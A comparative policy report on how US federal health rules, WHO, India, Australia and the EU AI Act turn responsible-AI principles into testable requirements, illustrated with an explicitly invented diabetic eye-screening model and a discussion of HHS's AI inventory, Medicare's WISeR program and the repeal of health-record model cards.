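# Responsible-AI requirements in healthcare and public policy: the US health department, WHO, India, Australia and the EU compared

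## From principle to measurable test

Machine learning is software that learns patterns from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use it to read scans and identify patients at risk, and governments use it to check insurance claims and watch for disease outbreaks. Health authorities and governments have published principles that they expect such systems to meet. An early set came from the World Health Organization, the United Nations' health agency, which announced six principles (WHO, 2021). BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025), an overview from an Italian site on law and the life sciences, lists them as autonomy, well-being and safety, transparency, accountability, equity, and sustainability. India has seven principles and Australia has six "essential practices", and all three sets share much the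 same values.

Safety and fairness are uncontroversial as principles but hard to apply when a hospital has to decide whether to use a particular company's model. The hospital needs to know whether the model is safe enough, whom it should be fair to, and how to measure that fairness. It can settle these questions from a published text only if the wording is exact enough, and the text's force depends on who has to obey it.

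### Principles, requirements and tests

A principle, such as WHO's "promotion of human well-being and safety", states a value without specifying what anyone must do, whereas a requirement tells a named party to do something. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires every federal agency to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, and Vought presumes that patient diagnosis qualifies. It is easy to check whether an agency ran the test, but the memorandum gives no figure for how well the model must perform.

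A measurable test closes that gap. Here, the term means a requirement that specifies the quantity to measure, the data to measure it on, the pass mark, and who checks the result. For example, a hypothetical rule could require an eye-screening model to detect at least 85% of people who have the disease, among at least 1,000 such people from clinics that supplied none of its training images, with a laboratory outside the company confirming the figure. If any of the four parts is missing, two honest people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it passed. A developer who can choose the statistic can report the most favorable one, and a developer who can choose the patients can pick easy cases. Without a pass mark, there is no way to decide whether the result is good enough, and without an outside checker, everyone else has to trust the developer's figure.

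Real texts often supply some of the four parts. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires "high-risk" systems, the Act's legal category for systems that must meet its detailed rules, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". The instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics behind it. A buyer therefore gets a quantity and a figure, but the developer chooses the quantity, and the Act sets no pass mark beyond "appropriate". Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, treats whether a system has documented accuracy and error rates as a yes-or-no question, and whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use as a judgement in context.

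Leaving the number out has some merit. A model that picks patients for a specialist's second look can tolerate more false alarms than a model that decides on surgery, so no single figure would suit both. The developer or the hospital can instead set its own acceptance criterion, or pass mark, before testing. This is much better than choosing a pass mark after the results are in, but whoever sets it usually also wants the model to pass. Some requirements need no number. Vought also tells agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. An auditor could check that without measuring the model's performance.

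### Who has to obey

It is easy to call all of this "mandated". For a private developer, most of it isn't.

Of the five main texts compared here, only the AI Act is law that a regulator or court can enforce against companies as well as public bodies. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's account of the Act's recent amendment, lists those it covers as providers (the Act's word for developers), deployers (those who use the system in their work, such as hospitals), importers and distributors. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the accuracy rules for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other. So as of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet require any developer to declare anything.

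A government can also set rules for itself. Vought addressed the memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies, and it "governs only agencies' own use of AI". The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed it with an *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* that sets goals for the department's divisions. HHS dated the strategy 30 September 2025, and the American Hospital Association (2025) reported its release on 4 December. Neither document imposes duties on companies that sell nothing to the government, but both may affect contractors indirectly, as Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* notes. The agency is responsible for testing, but under Vought's rules, an agency without access to a vendor's code or data may give the vendor evaluation data and collect the results. If the vendor refuses, the agency will find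 it hard to buy the product.

WHO, India and Australia offer voluntary guidance. WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* describes the agency's work as guiding Member States. WHO's most specific recent volume, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), covers large multi-modal models, the kind of general-purpose system that powers chatbots. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary of that guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, governments have the primary responsibility for setting standards.

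India's strategy shows why counting the word "must" in the five texts would be a misleading way to judge where a developer could get into legal trouble. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare describes its *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (SAHI, 2026) as "a guiding and enabling framework rather than a prescriptive or centralised mandate", and the Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026) uses the word "recommendatory". Yet SAHI's first recommendation is that AI solutions in healthcare "must be classified" by their likelihood of causing harm.

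Australia's text is the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, published in October 2025 as an update of the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The guidance now addresses developers as well as deployers, but it imposes no new duty on developers.

| Issuer | Main current document | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: HHS | *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, version 1.0 | September 2025, released December 2025 | HHS's own divisions, together with the federal memorandum behind it |
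| WHO | *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, with a later volume on large multi-modal models | 2021 and 2024 | Nobody; advice to member states |
| India: Ministry of Health and Family Welfare | *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (SAHI) | February 2026 | Nobody; recommendations |
| Australia: National AI Centre | *Guidance for AI Adoption* | October 2025 | Nobody; voluntary practices |
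| European Union | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | In force August 2024, amended July 2026 | Developers, deployers, importers and distributors |

The last column covers only these documents. Other laws, such as those on medical devices and personal data, may still apply to a product where the entry is "nobody", so that entry does not mean a developer is free to sell any product.

### A model that screens for diabetic eye disease

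A model that screens for diabetic eye disease can illustrate what a measurable test would have to specify. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and a patient may notice nothing until sight begins to fail. A trained reader can see the damage in a photograph of the retina, but trained readers are scarce in many places, so the job is an obvious one for machine learning. The Indian Ministry of Health and Family Welfare describes a real system, MadhuNetrAI, that lets health workers who are not eye specialists screen people from such photographs. The model described below is invented, and so are all its numbers.

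Suppose a company runs its model on photographs of 10,000 people with diabetes. Eye specialists have examined all of them, so the company knows that 1,000 have the eye disease and 9,000 do not.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 900 | 1,350 | 2,250 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 7,650 | 7,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 7,650 of 9,000, or 85%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 900 of 2,250, or 40%.

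So six in ten of the people whom the model sends on to a specialist do not have the disease. That looks terrible, but much of it is arithmetic. Healthy people outnumber sick ones nine to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms among them produces a crowd. Writing prevalence for the share of people who have the disease, the relation is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

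With a prevalence of 10% this gives 0.09 ÷ 0.225, which is the 40% above. If the same model is used in a town where only 2% of those screened have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, then among 10,000 people it flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 1,470 of the 9,800 who are not. The positive predictive value drops to about 11%. Under a rule that set a minimum positive predictive value without naming a population, the same model could pass in one town and fail in another.

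Plain accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The model gets 8,550 of 10,000 right, or 85.5%. A useless program that never flagged anybody would score 90%, because nine in ten people are healthy. The word "accuracy" in a legal text may mean something broader than this statistic. But if developers may choose the statistic, they could choose this one, even though it scores the useless program above the model.

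Sensitivity and specificity also trade off. A model of this kind typically gives each photograph a score, and the system flags those scoring above a threshold that someone chooses. Lowering the threshold detects more disease but also raises more false alarms. A system that flagged everybody would have 100% sensitivity and zero specificity, so a pass mark for sensitivity alone would be of little use. A sensible rule would set pass marks for both, measured at the threshold the clinic will use.

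A model is well calibrated if its risk scores match how often the disease occurs. If it reports a 20% risk for each of 500 people, about 100 of them should turn out to have the disease. If 200 do, the model is badly calibrated for that group, though it may still rank patients in the right order and so have good sensitivity and specificity. Poor calibration matters a lot when a doctor uses the percentage to decide how soon to see a patient, but little when a clinic sees only "refer" or "do not refer".

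All the figures so far are averages, and averages can hide a great deal. Subgroup analysis means computing them separately for groups such as women, rural patients or an ethnic minority. Of the 1,000 people with the disease, 800 live in cities and 200 in the countryside. The model finds 744 of the urban patients, or 93%, and 156 of the rural ones, or 78%. In other words it misses 7% of urban cases and 22% of rural ones, so a rural patient with the disease is about three times as likely to go home with a false all-clear. The overall 90% gives no hint of this, because four-fifths of the cases are urban. (Equal sensitivity is also only one way to define fairness, and it can conflict with others.)

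The 78% figure for rural patients is based on 200 people, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different result. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Here the interval runs from about 72% to 84%. If a rule set a pass mark of 85% for every subgroup, the rural result would fall short even at the top of its range. If the pass mark were 80%, the estimate would fall below it but the range would include it. A pass mark needs a convention for whether the model fails in such cases or gets the benefit of the doubt, and it also needs a minimum sample size. To narrow the range to three points either side, the company would need roughly 730 rural patients with the disease. If one in ten rural people has it, that means screening some 7,300. Subgroup requirements are therefore most expensive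 to test for small groups, which are usually the ones they are meant to protect.

If the 10,000 people attended the same hospitals that supplied the training photographs, the good results may partly reflect quirks that the model picked up there, such as one make of camera or one way of preparing the eye. External validation means testing the model on patients from places or times that were not used to build it. India has launched a platform that could serve this purpose, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI (BODH). News On AIR's *Health Minister Unveils National AI-in-Healthcare Strategy and Data Platform* (2026) describes it as evaluating models on diverse real-world health data without sharing the underlying datasets. Keeping the data from developers protects privacy and also prevents them from tuning a model to the test cases.

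A model that did well in an external test can perform differently later, as clinics buy new cameras, the patients who come for screening get older or younger, doctors change whom they refer, and the developer ships updates. This change in performance is called model drift. If the model found only 820 of every 1,000 cases two years later, the clinic might not notice. The people it flags go on to a specialist, so the clinic soon learns how many were false alarms, but the people it misses go home without further examination. In the original test, the model left 7,750 people unflagged, and 100 of them had the disease, or about one in 78. At that rate, a hospital would have to give full eye examinations to nearly 800 unflagged people to find ten missed cases.

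The share of patients flagged is an easier signal to track. The model originally flagged 22.5% of patients, and if that share jumps to 30%, something has changed. But the cause could be the model or the patients, and a steady share is little evidence of stable performance, since new errors can cancel out. Both the Indian ministry and Vought sensibly call for monitoring after deployment. A measurable test of drift would also need to specify how often to measure, which patients to include, and how large a fall in performance should take the model out of use.

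The company's model has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 85% and a 15-point gap between urban and rural patients. Could the company tell from any of the five texts, or from the binding rules that apply alongside them, whether the model passes?

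## The HHS strategy and the federal rules for the department's own AI

Suppose the company wants to supply its eye-screening model to the Indian Health Service, the HHS division that runs clinics for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The HHS strategy describes what the department hopes to achieve with AI, but the company would learn little from it about whether the model was good enough. The binding rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

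### The strategy and its metrics

HHS also includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance. The strategy is largely a plan for the divisions to share data, computing power and AI tools instead of each building its own. HHS groups its goals under five "pillars" and offers "metric examples" for each.

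| Pillar | Some of the metric examples |
|---|---|
| Governance and risk management | Share of high-impact uses with completed assessments and independent reviews; number of corrective actions |
| Infrastructure and platforms | Number of datasets published for AI; number of models reused across divisions; cost savings |
| Workforce and burden reduction | Share of working time saved; number of active users |
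| Research and reproducibility | Share of funded projects that meet documentation thresholds; tools adopted in trials and care |
| Care and public health delivery | Patients' blood sugar levels; hospital readmissions; sepsis deaths; overdose deaths averted |

HHS calls these examples "potential metrics" and gives no targets for them. Most count activity, such as assessments finished or models reused. The health outcomes in the last row matter far more to patients but are hard to trace to any one AI tool. Sepsis deaths in a hospital might fall because of a new warning system, or because the hospital hired more nurses. None of the examples measures how often a model is wrong, so the Indian Health Service could do well on nearly all of them while using an eye model that missed 22% of rural cases.

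Another weakness of the governance metric is that it covers only the uses HHS itself labels high-impact, so HHS would score 100% if it labeled only two uses and assessed both.

An AI Governance Board under the deputy secretary oversees major AI decisions. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) commits the board to meeting only at least twice a year, so the chief AI officer and the divisions handle much of the daily work. HHS also publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The fiscal 2024 inventory counted 271, including planned and retired uses, and HHS listed 104 of them as in "Operation and Maintenance".

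Earlier HHS documents put more weight on fairness. The department built its 2021 *Trustworthy AI Playbook* around six principles: AI should be fair and impartial, transparent and explainable, responsible and accountable, robust and reliable, safe and secure, and protective of privacy. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, HHS released its *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2025). According to the OECD's summary, *HHS AI Strategic Plan* (2026), the plan aimed to improve equity, outcomes and efficiency, and to manage risks such as bias.

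The strategy published eight months later does not mention equity. Its only reference to bias is in the phrase "unbiased peer review", and "FAIR" appears as an acronym for data that people can find, access, combine and reuse. Transparency, accountability and privacy remained after the change of administration, and reproducible research now has its own pillar. HHS still uses the word "trustworthiness", but now ties it to reducing security and privacy risks.

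### Which uses are high-impact

Most of M-25-21's safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. A use qualifies as high-impact only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on something the memo lists, such as civil rights, privacy, access to insurance or government services, or human health and safety. A use can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision.

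Some uses of AI are presumed to be high-impact. In healthcare, these include diagnosing and treating patients, assessing their risks, performing the medical functions of devices, deciding who gets care under public insurance, and controlling health-insurance costs and underwriting. The presumption also covers deciding who receives critical federal benefits and detecting fraud in government services. An agency official can rebut it by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition of high-impact. The agency must then publish a summary of the reasons, as far as the law allows.

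The term "principal basis" is open to interpretation. If a clinic refers everyone the eye model flags and sends everyone else home, the model's output is plainly a principal basis for the decision. But if a nurse also reads every photograph and treats the model's answer as a second opinion, an official could argue that the model falls outside the definition, and a footnote in the memorandum allows for such cases. Vought's list of AI risks includes those that arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, so an agency can acknowledge that a tool is risky and still exempt it from the safeguards.

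The argument would depend less on wording if the clinic recorded how often the nurse overrules the model, and how often she is right to. If she almost never overrules it, even when it is wrong, the model is effectively making the decision. Vought does not require agencies to collect this evidence before they rule a use out.

### The seven minimum practices

An agency with a high-impact use must follow seven practices.

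| Practice | What the agency must do | What it may decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test the AI against expected real-world outcomes, identify its benefits and plan how to reduce its risks | The statistic, the patients, the sample size and the pass mark |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs, effects on rights and privacy, and dates for reassessment; obtain an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Whether to support the expected benefit with numbers or with "qualitative analysis" |
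| Ongoing monitoring | Test and review the AI periodically, where feasible, to detect harm and changes in the system or its setting | How often to test, and how large a decline matters |
| Human training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI, so that they can interpret its output | The content of the training and the standard of competence |
| Human oversight | Make sure that people can intervene and that someone is accountable; add a fail-safe when practicable | How much oversight is "suitable" |
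| Remedies or appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | What is timely, and whether to use an existing appeals process |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use their comments in decisions | How to collect comments and how much weight to give them |

The right-hand column is long partly because the same rules cover eye screening, airport security and benefit fraud. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that, with this flexibility, well-funded agencies may build good safeguards of their own while poorer ones, including some whose tools matter most to low-income people, struggle to do the same.

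Testing is the practice closest to a measurable criterion, and an agency can do it without seeing the model's code or training data, which vendors often keep secret. The agency may give the vendor evaluation data and collect the results, or query the AI service directly and observe the outputs. For example, the Indian Health Service could submit photographs of patients whose diagnoses it already knows, count the right and wrong answers, and calculate sensitivity and specificity.

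Querying the service is better where possible. If the vendor runs the test on its own premises, the agency has to trust that nobody tuned the model to the photographs or altered the answers. Vought encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data, but this is purchasing advice, and an AI use can comply with the rules without following it. An agency cannot learn from either method why a model fails. If the eye model works badly with one make of camera, the agency will find out only if its test includes photographs from that camera.

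The independent review is a weaker check than its name suggests. The reviewer works for the same agency, but must have had no part in developing the AI. He or she looks for concerns or gaps in the impact assessment and reports them to the official who accepts the risk. Vought does not require the reviewer to repeat the tests or give the reviewer power to block the tool. A good reviewer could notice that nobody had tested the eye model on rural patients, but the official could still sign.

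M-25-21 falls furthest short of the Biden-era memorandum it replaced, M-24-10, on subgroup analysis. M-24-10 told agencies to test AI that affected people's rights for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. M-25-21 requires the impact assessment to describe, when applicable, what the data contain about groups protected by federal discrimination law, and to set out any plans to reduce unlawful discrimination. An agency can do both without calculating sensitivity separately for any group. Rural patients are also not a protected group, so an agency could complete a compliant assessment without measuring the eye model's 15-point gap between urban and rural patients.

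### When an agency must stop, and when it need not

Vought gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the practices. If a high-impact use lacks one of these practices, the agency must safely discontinue it, which is the strongest sanction in the memorandum. The rule for poor performance is softer. Agencies need a plan to suspend AI that is not performing at an "appropriate level", and must end the use if they cannot properly reduce the risk. An eye model with 60% sensitivity and complete paperwork could therefore continue if the responsible official considered 60% appropriate, while one with 95% sensitivity would have to stop if it had no impact assessment.

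Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. Some exemption makes sense, since the best way to learn how an eye model performs in a rural clinic is to try it in one. But Vought sets no maximum number of patients or months, so a pilot could grow large before anyone had to complete an impact assessment.

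The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but must find in writing that following it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also includes waivers in agencies' regular reporting. An agency with no active waivers or determinations must announce that publicly.

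OMB enforces these rules and can demand records and hold accountability reviews. Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a patient harmed by a non-compliant tool would have to sue under another law.

The company's own obligations would come through its contract. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI. To apply it, HHS plans contracts that protect privacy and civil rights and bar vendors from training separate models on HHS data without explicit consent. Its invitations to bid will only "strongly encourage" models that outsiders can audit. Under the compliance plan, HHS will ask vendors of tools already in use to supply updated documentation or tests "voluntarily". A vendor could refuse, though HHS might then have to stop using the product.

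Purchasing terms have since become more specific. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that AI-specific contract language from the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, would take effect on 19 October 2026 and would include some changes that industry groups had requested.

### What HHS has disclosed

In its compliance plan, HHS promised to apply the practices by the deadline and to stop using any high-impact tool that fell short. It also promised to develop a standard procedure for waivers by the end of fiscal 2026 (30 September 2026), almost six months after divisions might have needed one.

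HHS may have met the deadline, but it gave no public account of doing so. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and HHS was among those that neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. In June, HHS's inventory page still listed 29 January 2026 as its last review date.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, did better. FedScoop found that it had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from deployment. Waivers were rare everywhere. The only one FedScoop described was the Department of Energy's, for a document-search tool at a national laboratory.

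HHS's AI inventory grew by 65% in a year to 447 uses, the most of any agency, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The FDA's count rose by 148%, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS*. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reported that more than half of the department's uses were still pilots or not yet deployed.

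HHS labeled two of those 447 uses, or under 1%, as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* compared this share with 23% at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at Veterans Affairs. One of the two is a tool to verify the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children. The other, at CMS, checks identities as part of a system for eligibility workers. HHS listed both as not yet deployed, although according to the CMS entry, a contractor began using that tool in 2024.

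Differences between agencies explain some of this gap. Veterans Affairs treats patients directly at large scale, whereas much of HHS's work is research, grants and administration, and a chatbot that drafts emails should not need an impact assessment. NASA reported only one high-impact use out of 425. But HHS also runs clinics and pays for the care of tens of millions of people, and Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes both diagnosis and the allocation of publicly insured care. This makes HHS's count of two high-impact uses out of 447 hard to explain.

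HHS presumed that 13 uses were high-impact and then decided they were not. One of them extracts details about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. HHS had labeled it "safety-impacting" the year before, but now reasons that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and is not a principal basis for decisions. This is a fair argument if staff check the original notices. If they rely on the extracted data, a missed name could delay finding a child's parent.

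Another tool reads reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In the 2024 inventory, HHS wrote that AI would recommend which reports to handle first. The 2025 entry is very similar but does not mention prioritizing. If HHS removed that function, the lower label may well be right, but if it only rewrote the description, the children face the same risk with fewer safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the reading of "principal basis" might be "opportunistic", and complained that the justifications were only two sentences long. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

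Other agencies have taken similar steps. Around the deadline, the Department of Energy relabeled two deployed uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the practices. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Vought, however, lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

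The inventory also gives little detail on the safeguards themselves. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, found that it left questions about monitoring, appeals and public feedback unanswered. FedScoop noted that only one entry gave the location of a privacy impact assessment, which federal law requires for systems that collect personal information. Part of the problem may lie above HHS, in OMB's guidance. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), which called for OMB to fix the gaps.

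An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?* that the order left legal definitions unchanged for now. In October, HHS was offering the same strategy and compliance plan on a page renamed "HHS Super Intelligence Strategy & Implementation".

### A Medicare coverage tool

Medicare is the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. On 1 January 2026, CMS began WISeR, a program in which private companies use AI to help review whether Medicare should pay for selected services. Doctors and suppliers in the chosen regions can request approval in advance or have their claims go through medical review before payment (CMS, 2025). According to *The WISeR Model*, a blog post by the hospital-billing company Ensemble, the program covers six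 states, and a licensed clinician must review each refusal before the reviewing company issues it. The post also reports that the reviewing companies' pay depends on the savings from their refusals.

One reason for CMS to want stricter review is that unnecessary treatment can hurt people. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites an estimate that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. Refusing treatment that people need can also hurt them.

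WISeR appears to fit two of the categories presumed to be high-impact, the allocation of care under public insurance and the control of health-insurance costs. M-25-21 also covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf. A clinician makes the final decision on refusals, which could mean that the AI is not a principal basis for them, but human oversight does not settle the question under Vought's definition. Ensemble mentions no clinician for approvals, so those may rest on the software alone. WISeR is not one of the two high-impact entries in the HHS inventory. HHS may have rebutted the presumption, or it may not regard the companies' software as its own use of AI.

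When CMS chose the companies, it required applicants to describe their algorithm and how they would verify and validate it, according to Federal Budget IQ's *WISeR Medicare Decision Technology Kicks Off*. Even a thorough description can leave unclear how many wrong refusals CMS would tolerate.

A hypothetical example shows why that figure matters. Of 10,000 requests, 9,000 meet Medicare's rules and 1,000 do not. The software recommends refusing 800 of the invalid requests and 450 of the valid ones. It handles 95% of the valid requests correctly, yet 36% of its recommended refusals are wrong. If clinicians catch 300 of the 450 errors, 150 patients are wrongly refused. If the clinicians are rushed and catch only 50, the number rises to 400. The software is the same in both cases, so testing only the software would not reveal the difference. A company that earns more from refusals has a reason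 to set the software's refusal threshold low and to give its clinicians little time.

If CMS treated WISeR as high-impact, it would have to test the software, monitor it and make sure that patients could appeal. Counting successful appeals would be easy, but it would miss every patient who gave up on appealing. It would be better to have outside clinicians judge a random sample of approvals and refusals without seeing what the software recommended. CMS could also set in advance the share of wrongful refusals at which a company must stop using its tool. M-25-21 allows CMS to take these steps but doesn't require it to.

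## HHS rules for outside developers

If the company sells its eye-screening model to a private hospital instead of the Indian Health Service, neither M-25-21 nor the HHS strategy applies. Other HHS rules may apply. They differ in whom they bind and in whether they require that party to disclose information, make an effort or achieve a result.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Status in early December 2026 |
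|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, for certified health records | Companies that make the record software | Disclosure, plus some effort to manage risk | AI provisions end on 28 December 2026 |
| Section 1557 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals, clinics and insurers that take federal health money | Effort, plus a general ban on discrimination | In force |
| FDA device rules | Companies whose software counts as a medical device | A result, though FDA often judges it case by case | In force; FDA eased its decision-support policy in January 2026 |

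### What record companies had to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. The California Department of Justice (2026) notes that certified software is in use at almost every acute care hospital outside the federal system, and among roughly three in four doctors with office practices.

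ONC (2024) added AI requirements to the program in its HTI-1 rule. They covered decision-support tools built on models that "derive relationships from training or example data" (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). This would include a sepsis alert trained on past patients' data, but not a fixed reminder to offer a flu shot every autumn. From January 2025, companies had to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each such tool they supplied, which people in the industry call a model card.

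| Subject | What the company had to disclose |
|---|---|
| Output and funding | What the tool produces, who built it and who paid for it |
| Purpose | The intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautions | Known risks, limits and unsuitable uses |
| Training data | Which patients the data include, how representative they are, and whether the model uses traits such as race or sex |
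| Fairness process | How the developer tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | Who tested the tool on outside data, and how |
| Measured performance | Validity and fairness, on data from the training source and on outside data; any studies of the effect on patients |
| Maintenance | How, and how often, someone checks validity and fairness after deployment |
| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its faults |

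The performance row comes closest to a measurable test. It separates results on data from the same source as the training data from results on external data, but each developer could choose its own statistics. The maker of the eye model could have reported 90% sensitivity for validity and equal sensitivity in men and women for fairness, without mentioning the 15-point gap between urban and rural patients. A developer with no external results could mark the external-data fields as unavailable. HTI-1 also set no minimum performance level, so a tool with 60% sensitivity could stay in certified software if its card gave the figure.

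The duty also applied only to tools that a health-record company supplied as part of its own product. If the eye-screening company sold its model directly to a hospital, it would not have to fill in a card.

### HTI-5 removes the disclosures

In December 2025 the office published a proposal known as HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025). It would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, revised seven, and eliminated the model card requirement. The office received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

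ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it cuts 14 criteria and revises seven. ONC kept 20 others that it had planned to remove. Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC kept basic privacy and security requirements but removed the model card completely. It also removed the accompanying duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, which had included watching for model drift.

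GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the disclosure duty has about three weeks left. Health record companies have little reason to improve their model cards before then.

### Was the model card worth keeping?

ONC's main argument against the card was that it went unused. According to the California Department of Justice, which wrote to oppose the proposal, ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to study a card. It had found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had "accessed, recorded, or modified a single source attribute", and no research showing that the cards helped hospitals evaluate AI. Health record companies also complained that competitors outside the certification program did not have to provide cards. ONC expected that removing the burden would encourage innovation.

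Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, adds that ONC considers algorithm safety a matter for FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. HHS estimates the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year in perpetuity at a 7% discount rate. The model card accounts for only part of that figure, which covers the whole rule.

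The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data, argued that bedside doctors were never the main audience for the cards. AMIA's *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the cards as material for the committees that decide which tools a health system adopts. ONC is surely right that a doctor on a night shift will not read 31 fields before responding to an alert. Bedside use is still a poor measure of a card's value, because a committee that reads it once and rejects a bad tool protects every patient in the hospital. ONC also said it had found no evidence that administrators use the cards, but hospitals have little reason to publish the fact that a committee read a vendor's paperwork.

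California's own evidence came from an inquiry into hospital algorithms that it opened in August 2022. Many hospitals told the state that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how the vendors had built their models. The inquiry is good evidence that hospitals needed more information, but weaker evidence that model cards supplied it, because it started more than two years before the disclosure duty began.

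Supporters of the cards also cite surveys. The California letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 72% of physicians said that performance and validation data would be useful. But most people say yes when offered more information, and neither survey measured whether they would read it.

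AMIA's argument about timing is stronger. Companies had to comply by the end of 2024, so ONC had less than a year of experience to draw on when it proposed the repeal, and the companies had already paid to build the displays. AMIA considered the evidence insufficient to judge the cards either way and asked ONC how it had looked for evidence. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but it could equally justify extending the duty to the companies' competitors.

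Many other commenters took the same side. The American Hospital Association wanted ONC to keep the requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget, and the Medical Group Management Association warned that medical practices would have to assess vendors' tools themselves. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software companies, welcomed the final rule in general terms but did not mention model cards.

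Neither the California letter nor AMIA's describes how fully companies had filled in the 31 fields. An older study gives some idea of what a vendor discloses when no rule requires it. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, compared the documentation for 12 models from Epic, a large record-software company, with the items that published reporting guidelines recommend. The typical model's documentation covered only about two-fifths of those items.

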